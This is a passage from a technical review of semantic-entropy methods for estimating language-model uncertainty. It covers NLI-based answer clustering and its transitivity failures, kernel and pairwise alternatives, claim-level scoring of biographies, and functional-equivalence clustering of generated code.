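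$$\ln p(c^* \mid \text{with documents}) - \ln p(c^* \mid \text{without documents}).$$

Hu and colleagues put two answers in the same class if and only if each entails the other with a probability above a set threshold. They build the classes as connected components, which satisfies this definition only when the judge's verdicts are transitive. Suppose the correct length of the canal is 100 km, and the judge accepts 104 km as equivalent to both 100 and 108 but doesn't accept 100 and 108 as equivalent to each other. All three answers still end up in one class. A misleading document that moves most of the probability from 100 to 108 leaves the class's total unchanged, so the reward is zero when it should be negative. A separate reward for getting the final answer exactly right limits the effect of this error.

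*VISTA* offers some evidence on how much the choice of rule matters. It pools ten answers from each of six models before clustering, which gives many opportunities for chains. The sixty pooled answers contain 34,220 groups of three, compared with 120 for a single model's ten. Its judge also ignores differences in detail, a tolerance that can produce chains. When *VISTA* switched from connected components to a stricter rule based on mutual entailment, the number of flagged cases fell from 142 to 138. Nine of the ten most suspicious cases stayed in the top ten, and 18 of the top 20 stayed in the top 20.

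In a controlled test on models with and without a deliberately implanted bias, precision rose from 82.2% to 83.1% and recall fell from 91.6% to 89.5%. The paper concludes that chaining mainly affects marginal cases. The small changes support this for the paper's purpose of finding models whose answers are both uniform and unusual. But they don't show that the clusters themselves were almost the same, because chaining has two opposite effects on *VISTA*'s suspicion score that may partly cancel out. It can raise the score by making one model's answers look more uniform, and lower it by merging those answers with other models' answers.

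### How often chains break on short answers

In an appendix, Kuhn and colleagues concede that their implementation is not strictly transitive, because it makes some classification errors and is slightly "soft", sometimes matching answers that aren't quite equivalent. As a result, there is no unique set of clusters, and the grouping may depend on the order of the comparisons. They report that this caused no noticeable problem in practice, because the equivalences usually looked clear when they inspected the output, but they say future clustering methods could improve this.

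They based this on inspection and gave no count. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues later counted two kinds of inconsistency. Two answers are inconsistent within a cluster if they share it but don't entail each other. They are inconsistent between clusters if they entail each other but are in different clusters. For the canal, starting with 100 km makes 104 and 108 inconsistent between clusters, and starting with 104 km makes 100 and 108 inconsistent within a cluster. Connected components never produce inconsistency between clusters, and complete agreement never produces inconsistency within a cluster.

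They compared the original procedure with their own clustering method on five short answers to each TriviaQA question. The table gives the average number of inconsistent pairs per question.

| Model and method | Within clusters | Between clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, original procedure | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Llama 2 7B, new method | 0.002 | 0.030 |
| Falcon 40B Instruct, original procedure | 0.012 | 0.028 |
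| Falcon 40B Instruct, new method | 0.004 | 0.028 |

If these averages cover 500 questions, as in the paper's main experiments, the original procedure produced 15 inconsistent pairs for Llama and 20 for Falcon. Five answers make ten pairs, so each model had at most 5,000 pairs in total. More of the inconsistent pairs were between clusters than within them. We would expect this from chains like the canal example, where four of the six orders produce an inconsistent pair between clusters.

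These figures support the claim that order rarely matters for short factual answers. But they measure only whether the judge's verdicts are consistent with each other, not whether they are correct. A judge that always grouped "Paris" with "London" would have no inconsistent pairs. The setting also gives chains few chances to form, because a chain needs at least three different answers, and a model asked to answer as briefly as possible often gives the same answer repeatedly.

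### Merging cycles one pair at a time

The new method in the table is the clustering step of evidential semantic entropy, the score that treats a vague answer as a set of possibilities. The score represents "A entails B" by making A's set a smaller set inside B's, so the clusters must not entail each other in a loop. If A entailed B, B entailed C and C entailed A, each set would have to be smaller than itself. The algorithm removes loops as follows.

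1. Ask the judge about every pair of answers in both directions and record the verdicts in a table.
2. Put each answer in its own cluster.
3. Search for a cycle, meaning a path of entailments that returns to where it started. Two answers that entail each other form the shortest possible cycle.
4. Merge two clusters from the cycle. Keep an entailment to or from the merged cluster only if both of the old clusters had it.
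5. Repeat until there are no cycles left, then record the remaining one-way entailments.

The condition in step 4 stops a chain from growing. If the algorithm merges 100 and 104 km, it compares their links to 108 km. Only 104 had such links, so the algorithm deletes them, and 108 stays in its own cluster. The algorithm gives two clusters whatever order the answers come in, but 104 joins either 100 or 108 depending on which cycle the search finds first.

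When every cycle consists of two answers that entail each other, the result satisfies complete agreement. Longer cycles can cause inconsistencies. If the judge finds that A entails B, B entails C and C entails A, but finds none of the reverse entailments, the algorithm merges two answers that don't entail each other. This presumably explains the few inconsistent pairs that remain within clusters.

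Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues describe the trade-off as fewer inconsistencies within clusters but more between them. Llama's results fit this description, as its average count fell by 0.004 within clusters and rose by 0.006 between them. Falcon's fell by 0.008 within clusters and did not change between them. On 500 questions, these differences amount to two to four pairs, too few to establish how the methods compare in general.

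Deleting entailments that only one member has can also remove information needed for the score. Suppose "Elizabeth II" and "Queen Elizabeth II" share a cluster, but the judge finds that only the longer name entails "Queen Elizabeth". The algorithm drops that relation and then scores "Queen Elizabeth" as a separate person. The method also requires a verdict on every pair, whereas the original procedure can skip some comparisons.

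A system that has judged every pair can detect the problem by clustering the answers both by connected components and by complete agreement. The two methods give the same clusters exactly when the verdicts are transitive for that sample. If the clusters differ, the system can report both scores or flag the disputed answers.

### Testing transitivity with antonyms

Wu and Last (2025), in *Transitive self-consistency evaluation of NLI models without gold labels*, tested NLI models on sentences designed to make their labels conflict. They took premise-hypothesis pairs from standard NLI data sets and replaced one word of each hypothesis with its antonym. The model then labelled the premise with the original hypothesis, the premise with the altered hypothesis, and the two hypotheses with each other in both directions. Wu and Last kept only the cases where the model gave the two hypotheses the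 same label in both directions, either entailment or contradiction.

The test needs no human labels because it only checks whether the model's verdicts are compatible with one another. If the premise entails the original hypothesis, and the original and altered hypotheses entail each other, the premise must also entail the altered one. In one failure, the premise described a girl who is "not at all fat". A model judged that this entails "not very fat", and treated "not very fat" as entailing "not very thin", but it labelled "not at all fat" and "not very thin" as a contradiction.

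The table shows how often four models violated this rule on the three larger data sets.

| Model | MNLI | SNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 8.02% | 15.45% | 11.24% |
| RoBERTa-large | 8.79% | 5.01% | 7.05% |
| DeBERTa-large | 6.00% | 5.55% | 7.97% |
| ModernBERT-base | 9.87% | 19.44% | 11.53% |

On ANLI, a set of examples that people wrote to fool such models, the rates ranged from 0% to 50%. Only 801 of the altered sentences came from ANLI, and they were spread over three parts, so its individual rates are unreliable.

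Wu and Last found even more violations of another rule. If the premise entails the hypothesis, and the hypothesis contradicts the altered version, the premise must contradict the altered version too. DeBERTa-large broke this rule in 26.34% of cases on MNLI. Many of these violations would do no harm in ordinary clustering, because "neutral" and "contradiction" both keep two answers apart. They matter more for systems that rely on contradictions, such as those with a filter like Gautam and colleagues'. Violations of two further rules, which start from a neutral verdict, were rarer, at most 2.05% for DeBERTa-large on MNLI.

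DeBERTa-large also produced the inconsistency counts for TriviaQA, but the 0.006 reported there and the 6% reported here measure different things. The TriviaQA counts are averages over questions, most of which probably contained no chain to break. Wu and Last's rates cover only cases where the judge has already found the first two links. The low TriviaQA counts may therefore reflect how rarely chains occur in short answers, and the judge could be much less reliable when one does occur.

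The antonym test can't supply the missing rate for sampled answers, because its sentences are deliberately difficult and its inferences run only from premise to hypothesis, whereas a cluster needs entailment in both directions. A better test would be to sample longer answers to real questions, judge every pair, and count how often A matches C when A matches B and B matches C.

### Working without clusters

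Another way to handle chains is to avoid clustering, as kernel language entropy does. Nikitin and colleagues introduced this method in 2024, and Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues used it as a baseline. It puts the degrees of similarity between answers in a *kernel*, a symmetric table with a row and a column for each answer, and computes the table's von Neumann entropy, a measure from quantum physics.

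The calculation uses the table's eigenvalues, numbers that summarise how its rows overlap. After scaling the table so that its diagonal adds up to 1, write the eigenvalues as $\lambda_1, \ldots, \lambda_M$. The entropy is

$$-\sum_i \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i.$$

Suppose three answers each have a similarity of 1 with themselves. If they are unrelated to each other, every eigenvalue is 1/3 and the entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10. If all three are the same, the eigenvalues are 1, 0 and 0, and the entropy is 0. If two are the same and the third is unrelated, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the entropy is 0.64. Discrete semantic entropy gives the same values for three, one and two clusters.

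The kernel can also represent cases in between. Suppose the similarity is 0.8 between 100 and 104 km, 0.8 between 104 and 108, and 0.4 between 100 and 108. The eigenvalues are about 0.783, 0.200 and 0.017, and the entropy is 0.58. Listing the answers in another order rearranges the table without changing its eigenvalues, so the entropy is the same in all six orders.

Similarity-based scores also change more smoothly. If the judge's similarity for 104 and 108 km falls from 0.8 to 0.75, the entropy rises from 0.58 to 0.62. With connected components and a cut-off of 0.78, the same change would break the chain and raise the entropy from 0 to 0.64.

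But a judge's conflicting verdicts can still produce an invalid kernel. A valid kernel can't have negative eigenvalues, because the formula takes their logarithms. If we enter the canal verdicts as 1 for a match and 0 for a non-match, the eigenvalues before scaling are about 2.41, 1 and −0.41, so the table isn't a valid kernel. The version that Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues tested avoids this with a heat kernel, which treats the answers as points in a network and lets similarity spread along the links like heat. The answers 100 and 108 km then gain some similarity through 104, which is a gradual form of chaining. A setting controls how far the similarity spreads.

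In the paper's main results for two models on four data sets, kernel language entropy had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in five of eight comparisons, with an average gain of 0.003. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.815 against 0.817 for Llama 2 7B and 0.791 against 0.786 for Falcon 40B Instruct. The differences are far smaller than the confidence intervals. This fits the low inconsistency counts, since a method that handles chains better can't gain much when there are few chains. Testing on long answers would be more informative.

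The method depends on the judge as much as clustering does. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* describes clusters and graphs as different ways to build a set of meanings from the same pairwise relation between answers, and warns that the result is "only as faithful as the implementation" of that relation. If the judge gives 19 and 20 December a similarity near 1, the kernel treats two different dates as nearly the same answer. If the judge gives "Paris" and a full sentence with the same answer a low similarity, the entropy is too high. And because a kernel is symmetric, it can't represent that "Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth" but not the reverse.

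Some uses also need clusters. A user may want to know that seven of ten answers gave the same length for the canal, and a system that chooses the most common answer has to group the answers before counting them. Kernel language entropy gives a single number for the whole sample, so it can't provide these counts. A system that needs them still has to group 104 km with either 100 km or 108 km.

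## Biographies: answers that make many claims and agree in part

Each answer about the canal made one claim, but many answers make several, and two answers can agree on some claims and differ on others. If we ask a model who won the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, one sample may be "Jennifer Doudna" and another "Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna". Only the second, which is the full answer, entails the other, so the mutual entailment test treats them as different in meaning.

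Treating the two samples as equivalent would hide a real omission, because the missing name is half of the answer, whereas the date added to the answer about Darwin was a detail nobody had asked for. Separating them completely is no better, because it ignores the name they share. Suppose a third sample is "Jennifer Doudna and Feng Zhang", which replaces Charpentier with another gene-editing researcher. All three samples name Doudna, but they form three clusters with a discrete semantic entropy of ln 3 (about 1.10), the same as three samples with no name in common.

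The problem gets worse with length, because two paragraphs entail each other only if they make all the same claims. Suppose a model makes no mistakes about a person's life, but each biography it writes has an independent 50% chance of including each of ten facts. Two biographies then have a 1 in 1,024 chance of including the same facts. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so more than 95% of the time no two of them match. Each biography is then in its own cluster, and the entropy is at its maximum, the same as for a model that invents a different life story each time.

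Actual judges are less strict than this. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, clustered whole biographies written by five models and computed a score from the clusters. The score's correlation with the share of correct statements was between 0.31 and 0.47. A score that was always at its maximum couldn't correlate with anything, so their NLI model must have matched some of the biographies. But BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts without forming clusters, had a higher correlation for all five models, between 0.54 and 0.67.

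### One claim at a time

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with the problem by breaking each biography into claims. They had a 2023 version of GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. GPT-4 then listed the factual claims in them, 150 in all, or about seven per person. The researchers labelled each claim by hand and found 45 false.

Farquhar and colleagues used a question to keep the new answers on the same subject. Regenerating each sentence several times from the text before it and clustering the results would be simpler, but this fails because the new sentences are often about different things. One may describe the person's family and another their profession, which shows only that the model could have put the facts in a different order.

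1. A language model splits the biography into claims.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim might answer. The prompt forbids yes-or-no questions and tells the model not to give away the claim's specific facts.
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times, in as few words as possible, with the earlier part of the biography as context.
4. The judge clusters the three answers together with the original claim, and the program computes their discrete semantic entropy.
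5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

This takes 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole experiment. Suppose the claim is that a woman was born in Leeds, and the answers to "Where was she born?" are Leeds, Leeds and Bradford. The original claim joins the two Leeds answers, so one cluster has three members and the other has one, and the entropy is 0.56. The maximum for four items is ln 4, about 1.39. The procedure assigns this maximum if more than half of the answers contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", because GPT-4 often declined to answer.

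Including the original claim in the entropy calculation matters when the new answers all contradict it. If all three are "Bradford", their entropy without the claim is 0, and the procedure would miss the conflict. With the claim, the entropy is 0.56. That is still low for a claim that all three new answers contradict, and it is the same as when only one new answer was "Bradford".

The relaxed matching rule for biographies requires entailment in only one direction. It can match "Jennifer Doudna" with "Charpentier and Doudna", which names both winners, if the judge doesn't take the shorter answer to mean that Doudna won alone. It still separates "Charpentier and Doudna" from "Doudna and Zhang", because neither entails the other.

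Farquhar and colleagues compared their score with two simpler checks. One asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. The other showed it the regenerated answers and asked ten times whether the claim was true, then took the share of "yes" replies. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either, although the second check was slightly more accurate once the system rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims. The result comes from one old model and only 45 false claims, so it shows that the approach can work but gives little evidence of how well it works on current models.

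### What the decomposition assumes

The procedure assumes that a paragraph divides cleanly into claims. Farquhar and colleagues agreed with the division in every case in their data, but the biographies were short, averaging 442 characters. Splitting more complex prose can lose information. "She resigned after the scandal" might become "She resigned" and "There was a scandal", and a model that reverses the order of events would then pass both checks.

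It also assumes that each question leads back to the fact that produced it. Farquhar and colleagues say that the difficulty of writing such questions was the main source of errors. Suppose the model knows the woman's birthplace, but one of the six questions is "What is known about her early life?" The three answers may cover her school, her parents and an illness. That question contributes an entropy of 1.39 although the answers don't conflict, which raises the average for a correct claim from 0 to 0.23. Conversely, if a claim gives the wrong year and only one question asks about it, five consistent sets of answers can hide the disagreement.

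Some claims have no good question. Bouchard and colleagues give the example "Katherine Ryan was an actor." Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" has several right answers. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" has only one, but it reveals the claim. They suggest keeping the original sentence whole and asking which professions she held, because then only the complete list is right. But this brings back the problem of the two prize winners. If one sample lists all five professions and another lists four, mutual entailment treats them as having different meanings.

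Bouchard and colleagues tested the question method on a larger scale, with five models released in 2024 and 2025. The models wrote 500 biographies and 400 texts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. A language model split the texts into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia. With one question per claim, the best version of the method had an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.65, depending on the model and data set.

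A simpler method had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.79. It takes each claim $s$ and asks an NLI model how likely it is that each of $m$ other sampled texts, $y_1, \ldots, y_m$, entails the claim. The average,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} P(y_j \text{ entails } s),$$

is the model's confidence in the claim. Because this checks only one direction, it doesn't matter what else the other texts contain. It is also much cheaper. For a text with 25 claims, it needs 11 further calls to a language model when there are ten samples, whereas the question method needs 176 with six answers per question.

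The low scores for the question method do not fairly measure the 2024 procedure, which used six questions per claim and included the original claim in the clusters. Bouchard and colleagues' formula compares the answers only with one another, so if a text wrongly says that a woman was born in Leeds and all the new answers are "Bradford", the false claim gets full confidence. Bouchard and colleagues also split their texts more finely, which they think made good questions harder to write.

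*SeSE* (2025) reports much better results for discrete semantic entropy on long answers. Discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85 on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about a quarter of them false. Only the paper's own method, which measures uncertainty from a graph of claims and answers, did better, at 0.81 to 0.86. *SeSE* used GPT-5 mini to judge entailment, while Bouchard and colleagues used DeBERTa-large. The better judge may not be the main reason for the higher scores, because the models and data also differed.

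### Pairwise similarity instead of clusters

Partial agreement can cause trouble even when answers are only a few words long. In *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) observed that newer models gave longer answers even when asked to be brief. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.1 words per answer on five sets of questions, compared with 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. On SQuAD, the length of Llama 3.1's answers had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the number of clusters. As the number of clusters approaches the number of samples, discrete semantic entropy approaches the same maximum for every question and stops distinguishing between questions.

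Their method drops the clusters and uses the similarity of every pair of answers. If $f(a_i, a_j)$ is the similarity of answers $i$ and $j$, the score for $n$ answers is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\left(\frac{f(a_i,a_j)}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ controls how much the closest answers dominate the sum. A higher score means more uncertainty, though the values are usually negative and can't be compared with those of semantic entropy.

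By default, $f$ is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Jennifer Doudna" and "Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna" share two words, which gives a similarity of 0.57. With $\tau = 1$, this partly agreeing pair scores −1.50, about halfway between the score for two identical answers (−1.69) and the score for two answers with no words in common (−1.31).

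Word overlap is a crude measure of agreement, however. If the second answer lists the same two winners in the opposite order, ROUGE-L falls to 0.40, so a reversed list counts as less similar than a list with a winner missing. Two sentences that differ only in whether they name Paris or Berlin as the capital of France score 0.83.

The formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy when $f$ is $\tau\ln(1/n)$ for two answers in the same cluster and minus infinity for two in different clusters. The inner sum for an answer is then its cluster's share of the samples. Clustering therefore amounts to rounding every similarity to one of these two values.

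The new score had a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy for all six models tested, averaged over the five sets of questions. The gain was 0.04 for Llama 3.1 8B (0.83 against 0.79) and 0.01 for Llama 2 7B (0.80 against 0.79), as we would expect if length is part of the problem. The difference was larger for one-sentence summaries. The table gives results for Phi-3-mini, a small model, on a scale where random rejection scores 0 and a perfect ordering scores 1. BERTScore measured the quality of each output against a reference text.

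| Task | Discrete semantic entropy | Pairwise, entailment | Pairwise, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Translations | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The middle column is the most informative because it uses the same DeBERTa judge as the clustering. For summaries, most of the gain comes from keeping the judge's degrees of entailment instead of turning them into clusters. Kernel language entropy, which also works from degrees of similarity, scored 0.56 on the summaries. The further gain from word overlap may partly reflect the choice of quality measure, since BERTScore also compares words with those in a reference, though it uses their representations in a language model.

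Nguyen and colleagues did not test answers longer than one sentence. Even if the score works for paragraphs, it is a single number for all the samples, so a reader can't use it to identify which claims to distrust. Scores for individual claims can be used to edit a text. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the less certain half of the claims from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%.

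### When the other samples don't mention a claim

If one biography mentions a prize and another doesn't, the NLI model returns "neutral". The second text may cover other subjects, or the model that wrote the biographies may be unsure about the prize. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to separate these cases in *AGSC*, partly to avoid splitting every sentence into claims.

The method takes one of five sampled texts and compares each of its sentences with the other four texts. It averages the judge's probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. If neutral isn't the highest, the sentence stays whole. If neutral is the highest and the gap between entailment and contradiction is 0.1 or less, the method marks the sentence as irrelevant and skips it. If the gap is larger, it splits the sentence into separate facts and scores each one.

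In one example from Luo and colleagues, a text about the film *Black Swan* says that Darren Aronofsky directed it and co-wrote it with Mark Heyman. Another text lists Heyman and two others as the writers, but not Aronofsky. Mutual entailment would put the two texts in separate clusters. Luo and colleagues instead split the first text's sentence into three facts. They find support for Aronofsky as director and Heyman as writer, but not for Aronofsky as writer. If the judge were certain that this last fact was contradicted, the sentence's uncertainty would be one third.

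The gap is an unreliable sign of relevance, because it is also small when as many samples support a sentence as contradict it. Suppose one of the four other texts supports a sentence, one contradicts it and two don't mention the subject. If the judge is certain each time, the averages are 0.25 for entailment, 0.25 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral. Neutral is highest and the gap is 0, so the method discards the sentence even though the samples conflict on it.

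For the remaining sentences and facts, the method ignores the neutral probability and calculates support as entailment divided by entailment plus contradiction. If a judge gives 0.97 to neutral, 0.02 to entailment and 0.01 to contradiction, support is 0.67, even though the judge found almost no entailment or contradiction. Bouchard and colleagues compared this ratio with the plain probability of entailment, which is also low when a sample doesn't mention the claim. The plain probability did better for all five models on both data sets, which suggests that a claim missing from the other samples is more likely to be false.

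Luo and colleagues tested their method with three models on 500 biographies and 380 prompts covering 38 topics. They measured how strongly uncertainty correlated with the share of supported facts, where a more negative value is better. For GPT-4.1 mini's biographies, the correlation was −0.71, compared with −0.57 for LUQ-Atomic, an earlier method that splits every sentence, and the new method took about 60% less time. It had the strongest correlation in five of the six combinations of model and data set, but two of the six were close to ties. For Llama 3 70B on the varied topics, its correlation was only −0.18. The researchers found the best threshold for the gap on these same data sets, so the results may look better than they would on new text.

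The last step is a soft clustering of the sentences and facts by theme, such as a film's cast or its plot. These clusters group text on the same subject, whether or not it agrees. Each unit $h$ has a degree of membership $\gamma_{h,k}$ in every theme $k$, and its memberships add up to 1. The method averages the uncertainties $U(h)$ within each theme, then weights each theme by its total membership $M_k$. Luo and colleagues say that this reduces the influence of minor themes, but with $N$ units the published formulas give

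$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h \gamma_{h,k}\,U(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_h U(h).$$

The theme weights cancel, leaving a plain average over all the units. Yet the paper reports that removing the clustering weakened the correlation for GPT-4.1 mini from −0.37 to −0.20 on the varied topics. The formulas can't produce that difference, so either the code doesn't follow them or the comparison changed something besides the clustering.

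## Program code: different answers judged to mean the same

An NLI model can put programs that do different things in one cluster. It can make the opposite error with biographies of one person, putting them in separate clusters because no two make exactly the same claims.

Suppose a shop charges £5 for delivery but delivers free on orders of £50 or more. A user asks a model for a function that works out the charge, and two of the samples are `charge_a` and `charge_b` below. The other two functions are samples for a different task, adding up the whole numbers from 1 to n.

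```python
def charge_a(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5

def charge_b(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

def sum_loop(n):
    result = 0
    for i in range(1, n + 1):
        result = result + i
    return result

def sum_recursive(n):
    return 0 if n <= 0 else n + sum_recursive(n - 1)
```

Apart from their names, the first two functions differ by a single character. Both return 5 for an order of £49 and 0 for one of £51. For exactly £50, `charge_a` returns 0 and `charge_b` wrongly returns 5. The other two look quite different because one adds the numbers in a loop and the other uses recursion, repeatedly calling itself with a smaller number. But both return 10 when n is 4, and mathematically they agree for every whole number.

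A judge that relied on similar wording would wrongly treat the first pair as having the same meaning and the second as having different meanings. Functions also can't literally entail one another, because they are neither true nor false. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) notes that code has no ready notion of entailment and defines one by what programs do when they run.

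The natural replacement for mutual entailment is *functional equivalence*. If $f_y(i)$ is the output of program $y$ for input $i$, two programs $y$ and $y'$ are functionally equivalent when

$$f_y(i) = f_{y'}(i) \quad \text{for every input } i.$$

This is an equivalence relation, so in principle it divides any set of programs into non-overlapping clusters, but it is hard to tell whether it holds between two programs.

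### Eleven programs in one cluster

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well uncertainty scores predict whether code is correct. It is a separate study from the same group's work on biographies. The researchers used 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, a language for querying databases. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite. For each problem, a model wrote one program by always choosing the most probable next token, then ten more by random sampling. The researchers used the scores to predict whether the first program was correct. A Python or Java program counted as correct if it passed all the problem's unit tests, which check its output for particular inputs. For SQL, the researchers compared the query's result with that of a reference query.

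They first clustered the 11 programs with DeBERTa-large, the NLI model that Kuhn and colleagues used. On more than 80% of the Python and SQL problems, it put all 11 in one cluster, which makes semantic entropy zero whether the code is right or wrong. The table compares the resulting AUROC with that of functional entropy, which uses the same formula but clusters the programs by functional equivalence. Each range covers the five models, and the NLI column also includes a score based on the number of clusters.

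| Language | Problems | Solved correctly | NLI clusters | Functional entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 1,055 | 51–91% | 0.50–0.53, with one exception at 0.74 | 0.83–0.86 |
| Java | 386 | 48–57% | 0.48–0.56 | 0.63–0.70 |
| SQL | 270 | 21–45% | 0.47–0.58 | 0.67–0.84 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. Bouchard and colleagues write that the gap between the two methods exceeds 0.30 for most models on Python and SQL. Their figures are consistent with this for Python, but on SQL at most two of the five models can have a gap that large.

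Having so many problems with a single cluster limits the AUROC, but doesn't by itself bring it down to 0.5. GPT-4o mini solved about half of the Python problems. If it had failed every problem on which the NLI model found more than one cluster, the AUROC could still have been about 0.70, counting ties as half. The actual figure was at most 0.53, so even when the NLI model separated some programs, the split had little to do with whether the code was correct.

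The collapse was milder in Java, where the NLI model sometimes found two or three clusters, but its score stayed close to chance. The gap between the methods was smaller in Java mainly because functional entropy did worse there. CodeBLEU, which measures similarity in the text and structure of code, had a higher AUROC than functional entropy for one of the five models, Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.69 against 0.63), and about the same AUROC for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

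Bouchard and colleagues suggest that Java's rigid boilerplate makes the samples less varied. Another possible reason is that some Java failures have a cause that affects every sample, such as a task description that leaves out something the tests require. All 11 programs would then fail in the same way, and no method based on disagreement could detect the error. Such a cause would help explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 53% of the Java problems, which were translations of basic exercises, but 91% of the Python problems, which came from programming competitions.

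### Was it the NLI model or the clustering?

Bouchard and colleagues conclude that NLI models can't reliably distinguish programs that do different things, but one of their own results complicates this. They also tried a score that doesn't use clusters, which averages the NLI model's probability that the first program and each sample do *not* contradict each other. This score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL. The model's probabilities therefore contained useful information, and the clustering procedure lost much of it by turning them into yes-or-no verdicts. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar with one-sentence summaries.

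The fairest comparison for this score is the share of samples functionally equivalent to the first program, since neither uses clusters. The functional version did better in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and language, but by at most 0.16 on Python, and the two were about equal on SQL. Bouchard and colleagues think SQL may suit an NLI model better because its queries resemble English, though any such advantage didn't prevent the collapse into one cluster. They also warn against reading much into differences between methods on SQL, because there were only 270 SQL problems.

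The NLI model may not have received the full text of every program. According to CVS Health's *uqlm.nli.nli.NLI*, the documentation for the NLI component of the researchers' software library, the software cuts off text after 2,000 characters by default. Bouchard and colleagues don't say whether this limit applied in their experiments. If it did, the model would have received identical text for two programs that differed only after the cutoff. Java solutions to basic exercises are presumably shorter, which could be one reason for the milder collapse.

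Other studies provide less evidence. In *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation*, a small student project, Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi (2025) used a larger DeBERTa model to cluster solutions to 164 Python problems. They describe the clusters as inconsistent and suspect that the model responds to shared variable names and similar syntax. But semantic entropy averaged 0.55 with ordinary sampling, so many of the problems must have produced more than one cluster. The near-total collapse into one cluster may depend on the NLI model, the problems or the length of the programs.

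*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports a related failure with function calls, the structured requests a language model makes to run a software tool. Clustering by entailment gave an AUROC of 0.60, whereas checking whether two calls were identical strings gave 0.75. The test covered one small model, and it is unclear from the figures whether the errors were false merges or false splits.

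### Asking a language model what the code does

Bouchard and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of the NLI model to form their functional clusters. Gemini is given two programs and must reply "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent". The rest of the clustering procedure is the usual one. The programs are not run at this stage, so Gemini has to predict what each would do from its text.

This replaces the judge with a much more capable model and also changes the question from entailment to behaviour. Bouchard and colleagues didn't test Gemini with an entailment prompt, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the better question and how much from the better judge.

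The prompt for Python and Java defines equivalence as giving the same outputs for the same inputs, but it also instructs the judge to accept "minor variations in edge case handling". An order of exactly £50 is an edge case, so a judge that follows this instruction could put `charge_a` and `charge_b` in one cluster, even though only one of them is correct. The stricter SQL prompt requires the judge to separate two queries if they would return different results on even one valid database.

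Comparing programs by reading them is hard enough that researchers use it to test language models, as in *EquiBench* (2025) and *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025), whose title states its main finding. Bouchard and colleagues therefore checked their judge by running code from the strongest and weakest models in Python and SQL. They counted how many clusters of two or more programs were *pure*, meaning that all the members gave the same results. They also estimated how many equivalent programs the judge had wrongly separated from the rest of their group.

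| Language and model | Pure clusters | Programs wrongly separated |
|---|---|---|
| Python, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| Python, GPT-4o mini | 96.1% | 17.9% |
| SQL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | up to 45.1% |
| SQL, GPT-4o mini | 93.1% | up to 42.4% |

The Python check compared program outputs on 444 problems and left out cases with runtime errors. For GPT-4o mini, which often wrote wrong programs, 96.1% is good evidence that the judge rarely merged programs that behaved differently on the tests. The evidence is weaker for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because almost any grouping gives pure clusters when nearly all the samples are correct.

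The SQL check only compared whether queries passed or failed, so two queries that failed in different ways would count as matching. It also treated all correct queries as equivalent, although two queries can match the reference on one database and differ on another. So some of the splits that appear false may be correct.

Bouchard and colleagues regard false splits as the safer error because they make the model look less certain than it is. The AUROC here was good despite the false splits, but a user would still get unnecessary warnings about correct code.

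Because the procedure uses representatives, the order of the samples could also affect the result. Bouchard and colleagues shuffled the samples ten times for 100 problems in each of the same four settings, and the AUROC of functional entropy varied by 2 to 5 points. The share of samples equivalent to the first program can't depend on order, yet its AUROC varied by 2 to 6 points. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from the judge, whose verdict on the same pair can change when the comparison is repeated.

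### Running the programs instead

A system can also compare programs without a judge by running every sampled program on the same inputs and putting two programs in one cluster if all their outputs match. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) calls the list of outputs an *execution signature*. If a program crashes on an input, the signature records the type of error instead of an output.

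For orders of £20, £49, £51 and £80, both delivery functions have the signature (5, 5, 0, 0), so they share a cluster. Adding an order of £50 separates them:

| Function | £20 | £49 | £50 | £51 | £80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `charge_a` | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `charge_b` | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

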